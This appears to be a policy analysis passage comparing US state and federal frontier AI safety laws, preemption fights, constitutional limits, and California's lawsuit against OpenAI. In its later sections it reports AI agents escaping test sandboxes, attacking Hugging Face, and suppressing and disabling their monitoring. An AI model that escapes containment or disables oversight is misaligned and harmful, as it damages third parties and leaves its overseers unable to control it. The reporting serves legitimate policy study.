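A second state's law adds little if it copies California's, and if it differs, it gives the industry another example of conflicting rules. In January 2026 a coalition asked Congress for temporary preemption because of "growing regulatory fragmentation" (Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). Law firms disagreed about whether Illinois had made the fragmentation worse. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it added to an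 "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine thought the three states had created a de facto national standard.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Mandatory annual audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Died March 2026 |

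The second reading seems more accurate for frontier laws. A developer can meet all three enacted deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when Illinois requires it because someone is in imminent danger. The coalition of 130 groups called the state laws "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting", according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. OpenAI preferred a federal law but told an Illinois Senate committee that it saw a role for California, New York and Illinois in "advancing aligned frameworks".

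At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer and Communications Industry Association, gave a better example of a real conflict between state laws. Some require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the information sites could use to do it. Those are online safety laws, though, and have nothing to do with frontier models.

States could handle the dilemma as Illinois did, by keeping the shared definitions and thresholds and adding one duty. But developers would still have to deal with a different agency in each state, and lobbyists who tell Congress how many state AI laws there are would count the consistent ones too.

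### Who would do the work in a small state

Small legislatures have few staff and little time. Fiefia introduced HB 286 in the third week of January, and the bill was dead by March 6. Outside groups can help with drafting, as Secure AI did in Illinois, and lawmakers can help each other. Fiefia and a Vermont Democrat, Monique Priestley, lead a national task force on state AI policy.

Drafting a law is easier than enforcing it, because someone has to read the incident reports and judge whether a safety framework has any substance. New York will charge large developers fees to pay for its new office, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Utah's bill would have put money from fines into an enforcement account, according to the Better Utah Institute, so the account would have had no fines to draw on until the state won a case.

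Illinois has developers pay private auditors, and this may be the most realistic model for a state with a small budget. Fiefia said his colleagues wanted a way to require audits without expanding government. They also worried about conflicts of interest, since a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can switch to another after a bad report.

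## The case for Washington first

The federal government has the money and testing staff that a small state lacks, and one act of Congress would apply to every developer in the country. Technology companies and free-market groups want Congress to create a single set of rules, preferably light ones. Some safety advocates want stricter rules and look to Washington because it has powers that no state has. Both groups can end up supporting the same bill, so most of the bargaining has been over what states would have to give up.

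### One rulebook

Free-market critics see the California effect as the problem. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, warns that one legislature's preferences will decide the country's AI policy unless Congress steps in. The objection is partly about democracy, since people in Ohio can't vote out a California state senator, and partly about cost. R Street cites figures from Engine, a start-up advocacy group, showing that a slight change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, while a typical start-up has about $55,000 a month to run on.

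The cost argument is fair against many of the nearly 50 AI bills then pending in Sacramento. It is much weaker against frontier safety laws, because a company with $55,000 a month to spend cannot afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

The chief economist of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reported. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Frontier safety laws are a tiny part of that total, so even if the estimate were right, it would be of little use for working out what SB 53 costs anyone.

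At the December panel, the association's Matt Schruers put the case more modestly. According to Keith, he said the objective was a harmonized approach across the country, not preemption "for its own sake." In principle, that would allow a demanding federal law, as long as it set a single national standard.

OpenAI has asked for something milder than R Street wants. According to R Street, the company proposed in a letter to Newsom that developers follow national and global guidelines while Congress works out a uniform law. States would then treat compliance with the federal standard as compliance with their own. California could keep its law under this plan, but the law would require nothing extra of developers who met the federal standard.

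This matters to safety organizations because it helps them judge what industry might make concessions to get, though it doesn't show that a federal law would make AI safer.

### Powers that no state has

California can't provide some of what safety advocates want. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified information, which the federal government controls. California also has no staff comparable to that of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. According to CSIS, CAISI tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

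Washington also controls exports. On June 12, 2026, the government issued a directive blocking non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. The same powers cover the advanced chips that foreign developers need. And the Constitution forbids states from making treaties, which matters to anyone who thinks limits on American developers will fail unless China accepts similar ones.

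A federal duty is also more legally secure. Congress can regulate interstate commerce directly, so developers couldn't challenge a federal law as a burden on that commerce. No other legislature could preempt it, either.

Several people who work on AI safety have ranked a federal bill above anything a state has produced. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought it was worth pursuing because federal third-party evaluation could build capacity outside the executive branch and give insight into how developers use their own models internally. Both remarks come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, so it probably underrepresents doubters. Bullock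 added that passing such a law "still seems like a pretty heavy lift". Neither man said in those remarks that advocates should stop working in the states.

The federal government may not use its powers for safety, which weakens the argument from federal powers. CAISI's agreements are voluntary. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April, the White House considered requiring government review before release, but the June order only set up a voluntary scheme. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had yet shipped, according to Lau and colleagues.

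A federal duty can also fail. A later Congress can repeal it, and an administration that dislikes it can leave it unenforced nationwide.

The case for Washington first depends on what an organization wants. If it wants tighter export controls or a treaty, it has to work in Washington. If it wants developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, states can require that too, so the organization has to compare what Congress is offering with what it would have to give up in return.

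### The June draft

The main offer comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

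The draft's safety provisions applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a safety framework and, before releasing a model, disclose which risks they had assessed and what they had found. Every six months, licensed independent auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would check that the developers were following the framework. Broadband Breakfast reported that penalties ran up to $1 million per violation per day. By comparison, Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The draft would also have written CAISI into law and given it $300 million over three years.

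In return, for three years states could not pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. A document from Trahan's office listed two California laws that would be at least partly preempted, one on disclosing training data and one on watermarking AI content. It said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), however, reported that the draft would leave the Illinois law alone. Roll Call's account is more convincing because it relies on the sponsor's explanation.

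The audit and transparency duties would have expired along with the freeze after three years unless Congress renewed them. Both sides would then have had a reason to negotiate again, because developers would want to keep the freeze and safety groups would want to keep the duties.

The sponsors split up the package because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

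### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Republican sponsor Erin Houchin of Indiana cited the OpenAI escape, which was in the news that week, as exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't be kept secret (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

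The bill has three tiers, and each one adds to the duties of the tier below:

- Every firm that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks before deploying it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. To count as large, a firm must have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. Like New York's original bill, this would reach well-funded start-ups that SB 53's revenue test can miss.
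- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also keep an independent verification organization on hand to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The last duty goes further than the Illinois audits or any other state law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would have to alert the Commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger.

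The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary suspend the development, release or even internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring ten years in prison.

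The drafting has some weaknesses. Commerce may raise the computing threshold but may not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law won't cover those models. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct, although they could lose their licenses. State attorneys general could sue developers under the federal act, but under the verification section, a suit by the US attorney general over the same violations would pause the states' suits. An unsympathetic administration could use that provision to take over a case and pursue it less forcefully.

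Money is another worry. The sponsors' summary covers all nine sections of the bill but mentions nothing like the $300 million in the June draft. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen had already said of the June version that the law would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Audit every six months | Annual audit; continuing assessment of the largest developers |
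| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate AI development | Those on three subjects related to catastrophic risk |
| Length of preemption | Three years | Permanent |

### What states would lose under Section 9

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act says that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" could be read as sparing laws already in force.

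The savings clauses protect four kinds of state law: general laws that don't single out AI developers; rules for businesses and people who use AI, including consumer protection and civil rights laws; protections for minors; and rules for how a state itself buys and uses AI.

A direct limit on what developers may do, such as the cap on automated AI research that AI Special Session wants, doesn't obviously fall into any of the three areas. But Section 9 covers any requirement that a developer get outside approval before training or releasing a model. So the bill would displace most of what California has already passed, while leaving the state some room to pass something stronger other than a licensing scheme. A developer would surely argue that a state shutdown order conflicted with the Commerce secretary's powers, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

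The preemption protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the federal duties begin only at 10²⁶ operations. A state couldn't require a developer just below that threshold to disclose its catastrophic risks, and the federal government wouldn't either.

Timing is a bigger problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, pointed out that the preemption would start immediately, while the market for private verifiers could take years to develop. Developers would also have a year to publish their first federal framework. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, California could no longer enforce SB 53's framework requirement from that day, but the federal requirement wouldn't take effect until July 1, 2028. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the preemption never expires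 and that developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a risky model.

Trahan has since moved to floor preemption in the outline she published on November 19. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The July text is still the only complete version of the bill. As of December 1, Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

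### What the elections changed

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They will chair the committees and decide which bills get a vote, so they will be able to write their own AI bill rather than work from the Obernolte–Trahan draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in June the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said that draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

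The public seems to be on their side. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers were a major factor in their choice of candidate. An Annenberg survey earlier in the year, which Hendrix cites, found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Neither figure shows that respondents were thinking about catastrophic risk.

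But 56 senators are not enough to pass an ordinary bill if the minority resists, because ending debate takes 60 votes, so Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is eleven more senators and, with every member voting, about 31 more representatives than the party has. Trump's White House was skeptical in June of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The White House did consider compulsory testing after the Mythos scare, so a veto isn't certain, but an organization that wants a strong federal law before 2029 has to plan for a veto.

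Democrats may also get in each other's way. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI but lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't given his view of the idea. H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and it expires when the current Congress ends in January. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Trahan will have to introduce her version as a new bill, and it will compete for attention with investigations of Nvidia, data centers and the administration's chip sales.

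Congress also shows signs of cooperation. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by one Republican and two Democrats. Export controls have an easier route than safety duties because supporters are trying to attach them to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Jeffries and the outgoing Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, both favor adding chip restrictions to the bill. Congress therefore seems closest to acting on export controls, which states have no power to impose.

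### A standard in return for preemption

In June, Obernolte and Trahan offered a strong national standard in return for a limit on state laws. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported their draft. NetChoice, another trade group, complained that "aggressive" audits could expose trade secrets. Not all Republicans supported preemption, and Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter".

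Safety groups disliked the preemption clause too, but they disagreed about the value of the rest of the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control and defended the independent audits, but he objected to how much the draft would preempt in exchange. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said. Carson thought preemption would be a "generational mistake" that turned the states' floor into a federal ceiling. The week the draft came out, his group launched advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws.

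The disagreement is partly about which losses to count. A group that cares only about catastrophic risk loses little if California can't make developers summarize their training data, but one that also works on child safety or consumer protection may lose a lot, especially if courts read "development" broadly. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away existing and future laws of that kind "for nothing in return".

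The other part is a forecast. A group focused on catastrophic risk should accept a freeze if the federal duties improve on existing state law by more than the states themselves would have during the freeze. In June the federal side looked good, since the draft provided for two audits a year and no state yet had an audit duty in force. But a freeze passed that summer could have kept California from adopting the testing and shutdown powers that Newsom's advisers recommended in November. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, said at the December panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." On the other hand, the federal duties would have been law by then, while California still hasn't enacted the recommendations.

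Narrowing the preemption won some groups over. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because it would have kept states from passing even light transparency rules. It backed the July bill once the clause covered only the catastrophic risks the bill addresses, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, which had led the coalition against the 2025 moratorium, called the new version "very much a step in the right direction", though he said important issues remained. So several groups that fought preemption in 2025 or in June were willing to negotiate over it, and they cared more about its terms than about the principle.

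A floor makes the deal very easy for safety organizations to accept, but it takes away most of what industry was getting in exchange. Companies would gain a common minimum, but California could still add to their duties every year. It is hard to see why CCIA, four Republican senators, or Trump would support that.

Some terms between a floor and the July bill might do better. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. That would remove the gap of up to a year when no framework duty applies, and it would burden developers very little, because they would only have to keep doing what state law already requires.

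## Whether a California law binds developers everywhere

The Sacramento-first strategy depends on California's rules applying to developers' work in other states. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, expects SB 53 to influence companies nationwide because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California and do a lot of business there. That is probably right, since SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports. Nationwide influence is much less certain for stronger measures, such as a power to stop a training run, because a developer can move the run to Texas and a court may doubt that California can regulate it there.

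### What each duty attaches to

Developers can't limit some legal duties to one state. Each model has one set of weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds. If California makes a company publish how it protects those weights, the same disclosure applies to the model used in Fresno and Boston. Companies can easily apply other duties state by state, because they can work out roughly where a user is and refuse to serve that person, as gambling sites already do.

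| Duty | What it attaches to | Could a developer confine it to California? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | The firm and its frontier models | No |
| Report an incident | An event, wherever it happens | No |
| Submit to an audit | The firm's records and systems | Hardly |
| Protect whistleblowers | An employee | Yes, to staff who work there |
| Shut down a model | A service, or the servers behind it | Yes, if blocking local users is enough |
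| Limit training | A training run | Yes, by training elsewhere |

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it. If a developer promises in its framework to run a certain test before each release, it has to run that test wherever its engineers are. But the developer decides what to promise, so the standard that California extends to other states is largely one the developer chose.

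An audit is nearly as hard to limit to California, because an auditor checking whether a company followed its framework needs records from every site where the company trains or tests models.

Shutdowns are different because a developer ordered to stop offering a model to Californians could comply by blocking users in the state. That would not stop a model that was attacking other companies from a data center in Texas. To do that, California would have to order the developer to switch off the servers, which is a much bolder use of state power.

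### A developer that trains in Texas

A company with $2 billion in annual revenue might have its headquarters and researchers in San Francisco, train its models in a Texas data center, and have customers in every state.

The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cover this company wherever its computers are. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The revenue test counts everything the company and its affiliates earn, including from sales outside California. AB 2013, an earlier California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, applies to systems "made publicly available to Californians", a phrase that SB 53's definitions do not contain.

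Most of the law's duties then reach into Texas:

- The framework has to cover all of the company's frontier models. It must describe how the company secures unreleased weights, and in this case the weights are in Texas.
- The company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. To "deploy" means to make the model available to a third party, so a first customer in Ohio is enough.
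- The company has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If it loses control of a model in Texas and someone there is hurt, it has to report that to Sacramento.
- If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might well be a Texan one.
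- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The duty isn't limited to use in Californian offices.

The whistleblower provisions protect the San Francisco researchers but probably not the technicians in Texas. Nothing in SB 53 prevents the company from training the model.

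### If the company leaves California

If the company moved its headquarters and all its researchers to Austin but kept selling to Californians, it would still meet SB 53's definitions, although California would find it harder to enforce the law.

California courts presume that a state statute doesn't govern conduct outside the state unless the Legislature made that intention clear. Since SB 53's definitions don't specify a location, a judge might read them as covering only developers with some tie to California, though selling there would probably be enough.

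The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits who can be sued in a California court. A company that sells to Californians can be sued there over claims connected with those sales. A claim about the framework for a model sold in Los Angeles seems connected enough, but a claim about the assessment of a model used only inside the company's Austin office may not be. The relocated researchers would also lose their whistleblower protection.

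To escape SB 53, the company would have to give up its customers in California too, where roughly one in nine Americans live, and it would still face the New York and Illinois laws. No large developer seems likely to do that to avoid publishing a framework.

Developers might move some work out of California to avoid a more burdensome duty. If the state capped automated AI research, as AI Special Session wants, a developer could move just the affected team to Nevada and keep all its customers.

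Leaving California would also have drawbacks for a developer. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. But a company that moved to another state could keep its funding more easily than it could relocate several thousand engineers.

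OpenAI is also tied to California through its 2025 restructuring, which Attorney General Rob Bonta had to clear. He said at the time that the company had committed to staying in the state. He also obtained security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a summary of a Politico report in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This gives the state leverage over OpenAI that it doesn't have over other developers.

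### What the Constitution leaves to one state

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this that states can't obstruct that commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause.

The firmest part of the doctrine is the rule against discrimination, which generally bars a state from favoring its own businesses over out-of-state ones. SB 53 should easily satisfy this rule, because its thresholds are the same for everyone and it mainly burdens companies in California.

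A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court strikes down such a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefits. In that case, Arizona had told a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its plant in California, which would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled against Arizona.

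The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there would have to rebuild their barns or lose the California market. The producers conceded that the law didn't discriminate, but argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

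All nine justices rejected that rule. This helps California a great deal, because a company can't defeat SB 53 just by showing that the law changes what developers do in other states.

The justices split over *Pike*, and the producers lost by five votes to four. Three of the five justices in the majority thought judges should not weigh animal welfare against farmers' costs. Four of the five thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden. But six of the nine justices accepted that courts can do this kind of weighing in a suitable case, so the *Pike* test remains a threat to state AI laws.

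### Why a court might distinguish pigs from models

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether SB 53 satisfies these tests. A challenger would start by pointing out that SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a large enough model, with no mention of a sale. The pork law set a condition for selling pork in California, so a farmer who didn't sell there could ignore it.

Two older cases support this argument. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois corporate takeover law that could block deals between people in other states. The *Ross* opinion didn't overturn *Edgar*, and described the Illinois law as directly regulating transactions wholly outside the state.

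The second case concerns a California law that required sellers of fine art to pay the artist a royalty on resale. The law applied to California residents even when the sale took place in New York. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states struck down that part of the law, because the seller's residence in California wasn't enough to let the state regulate a sale made elsewhere.

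California's best reply, at least while the developers stay in the state, is that SB 53 regulates decisions executives make in San Francisco about what goes into the framework and whether the company follows it. The art case, by contrast, involved an auction in New York. It also came eight years before *Ross*, and it isn't clear how much of its reasoning survives.

SB 53 should also pass the balancing test. Its burden is small, because several developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets them meet the transparency duty with a system card, which many release with a new model anyway. California can argue that the benefit is a lower chance of mass deaths, some of them in California. A challenger would answer that publishing a document prevents very few catastrophes and the benefit is speculative. That is a reasonable criticism of the policy, but after *Ross* it is probably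 a weak argument for striking the law down.

### Power over training

The balance looks different if California stops a training run in Texas. The order would directly control conduct in another state, and the delay might cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Texas might also want the run to continue. If every state had a disclosure law like SB 53, a developer could publish the same framework for all of them, but if every state could halt training, any one of them could stop a run that the other forty-nine allowed.

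The Legislature could reduce the risk by copying the pork law and barring companies from offering a model to Californians unless an outside body had tested it during training. A developer could still train in Texas, but it would have to accept the tests or lose its Californian customers. Under *Ross*, this is the safest way for one state to influence how companies in other states make their products.

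But such a law would reach only models the developer wants to sell. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI hadn't released. A company that used a model only to speed up its own research could avoid a sales condition indefinitely.

When developers use their models internally, California's power over them depends on the people and offices within its borders. It can forbid a researcher in San Francisco to start a dangerous run, even on servers in Texas, and has a much better chance of defending that rule in court than if the researcher worked elsewhere. But it loses that power if the researcher leaves the state. So the limits on training and automated research that would do most to reduce the danger are also the ones a developer could most easily avoid by moving.

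### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

Disclosure duties raise a different constitutional problem. The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and companies can invoke it too. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to give purely factual, uncontroversial information about its own products, but stricter when the state requires the business to express an opinion.

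xAI has already tested this argument against AB 2013. It sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. In its motion for an injunction, xAI argued that the law was unconstitutional on its face. Bonta replied that AB 2013 requires only "factual and commercial information", according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

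On March 5, 2026, the judge refused to block the law while the case continued. In the order, the judge criticized xAI for its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). That leaves room for a better-prepared challenge by xAI or someone else.

SB 53 is somewhat easier to challenge in court than AB 2013, because a summary of catastrophic risk is partly a prediction, on a subject where experts disagree sharply, while a list of training data is factual. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states sided with Elon Musk's social media company against another California law, which required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought this probably forced companies to take positions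 on contested political questions.

California could answer that SB 53 is about a company's own engineering. The law doesn't require developers to reach a particular conclusion about the danger, and it lets them set their own risk thresholds. It also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although developers must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years. The confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services should be even easier to defend, since regulators in many industries receive similar ones.

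The published risk summaries are therefore the part of the law most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. But the First Amendment binds Congress too, so this is no reason to prefer federal law. If a court ruled that California can't make developers publish risk assessments, the transparency duties in the FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable on the same grounds.

### The first year of compliance

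The public can see only part of how developers have complied since January 2026. Developers post their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, but incident reports and internal-use assessments go to the state, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of the incidents, but only in anonymized, aggregated form, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

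Judging by the published documents, SB 53 has not kept developers from cutting back their safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, KQED reported in July. The law allows this. A large developer that materially changes its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

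The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the reporting duty. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack, because an incident generally has to kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The statute defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the attack fell far below those thresholds. Late amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

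KQED went a bit too far in also saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion appears in only one of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident. That definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does not require an injury. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability. If the models also deceived OpenAI's monitors to escape, there is at least an argument that the company had to report it.

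A later case fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this depends on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised the risk of catastrophe. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

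By early December, there was no public sign that California had collected a penalty under SB 53.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's main enforcement effort in 2026 relies on laws much older than SB 53. Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in the fall. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader probe of the cybersecurity risks of the company's models. Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53.

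A plaintiff can use a violation of almost any other statute to show that a practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, so the state could still use an SB 53 violation in the case. But it doesn't need SB 53 to win. It can argue that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that its testing endangered the public, and companies' duties not to do either long predate frontier models.

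According to the complaint, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, after OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that not all of these incidents were attacks on other companies.

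Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. He also wants a court order requiring the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The order matters much more than the penalties, which are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 escapes as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. Under SB 53, a single violation can cost up to $1 million.

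OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. As of November 17, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

The suit shows that a state can act against a frontier developer without a frontier AI law. Alabama has no such law, but its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the same attack in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). At least eight states had already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, also names Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. These states can all act even if OpenAI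 is headquartered elsewhere, although California is better placed to argue that the risky testing happened on its territory.

Under general law, a judge decides how much monitoring was adequate, after the damage and perhaps after years of litigation. SB 53 gives the state a more definite standard, because a large developer has to comply with its own framework and can't make materially misleading statements about doing so. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, Bonta might have been able to bring an SB 53 claim on the same facts.

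A broader reporting duty would have helped the California Attorney General more. He accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If SB 53 had required developers to report every escape from a test environment, the state could have been receiving those details since January.

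## What Sacramento has passed and what it dropped

In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had a much broader reporting duty than the law he signed a year later. It would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an AI safety incident. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody got hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

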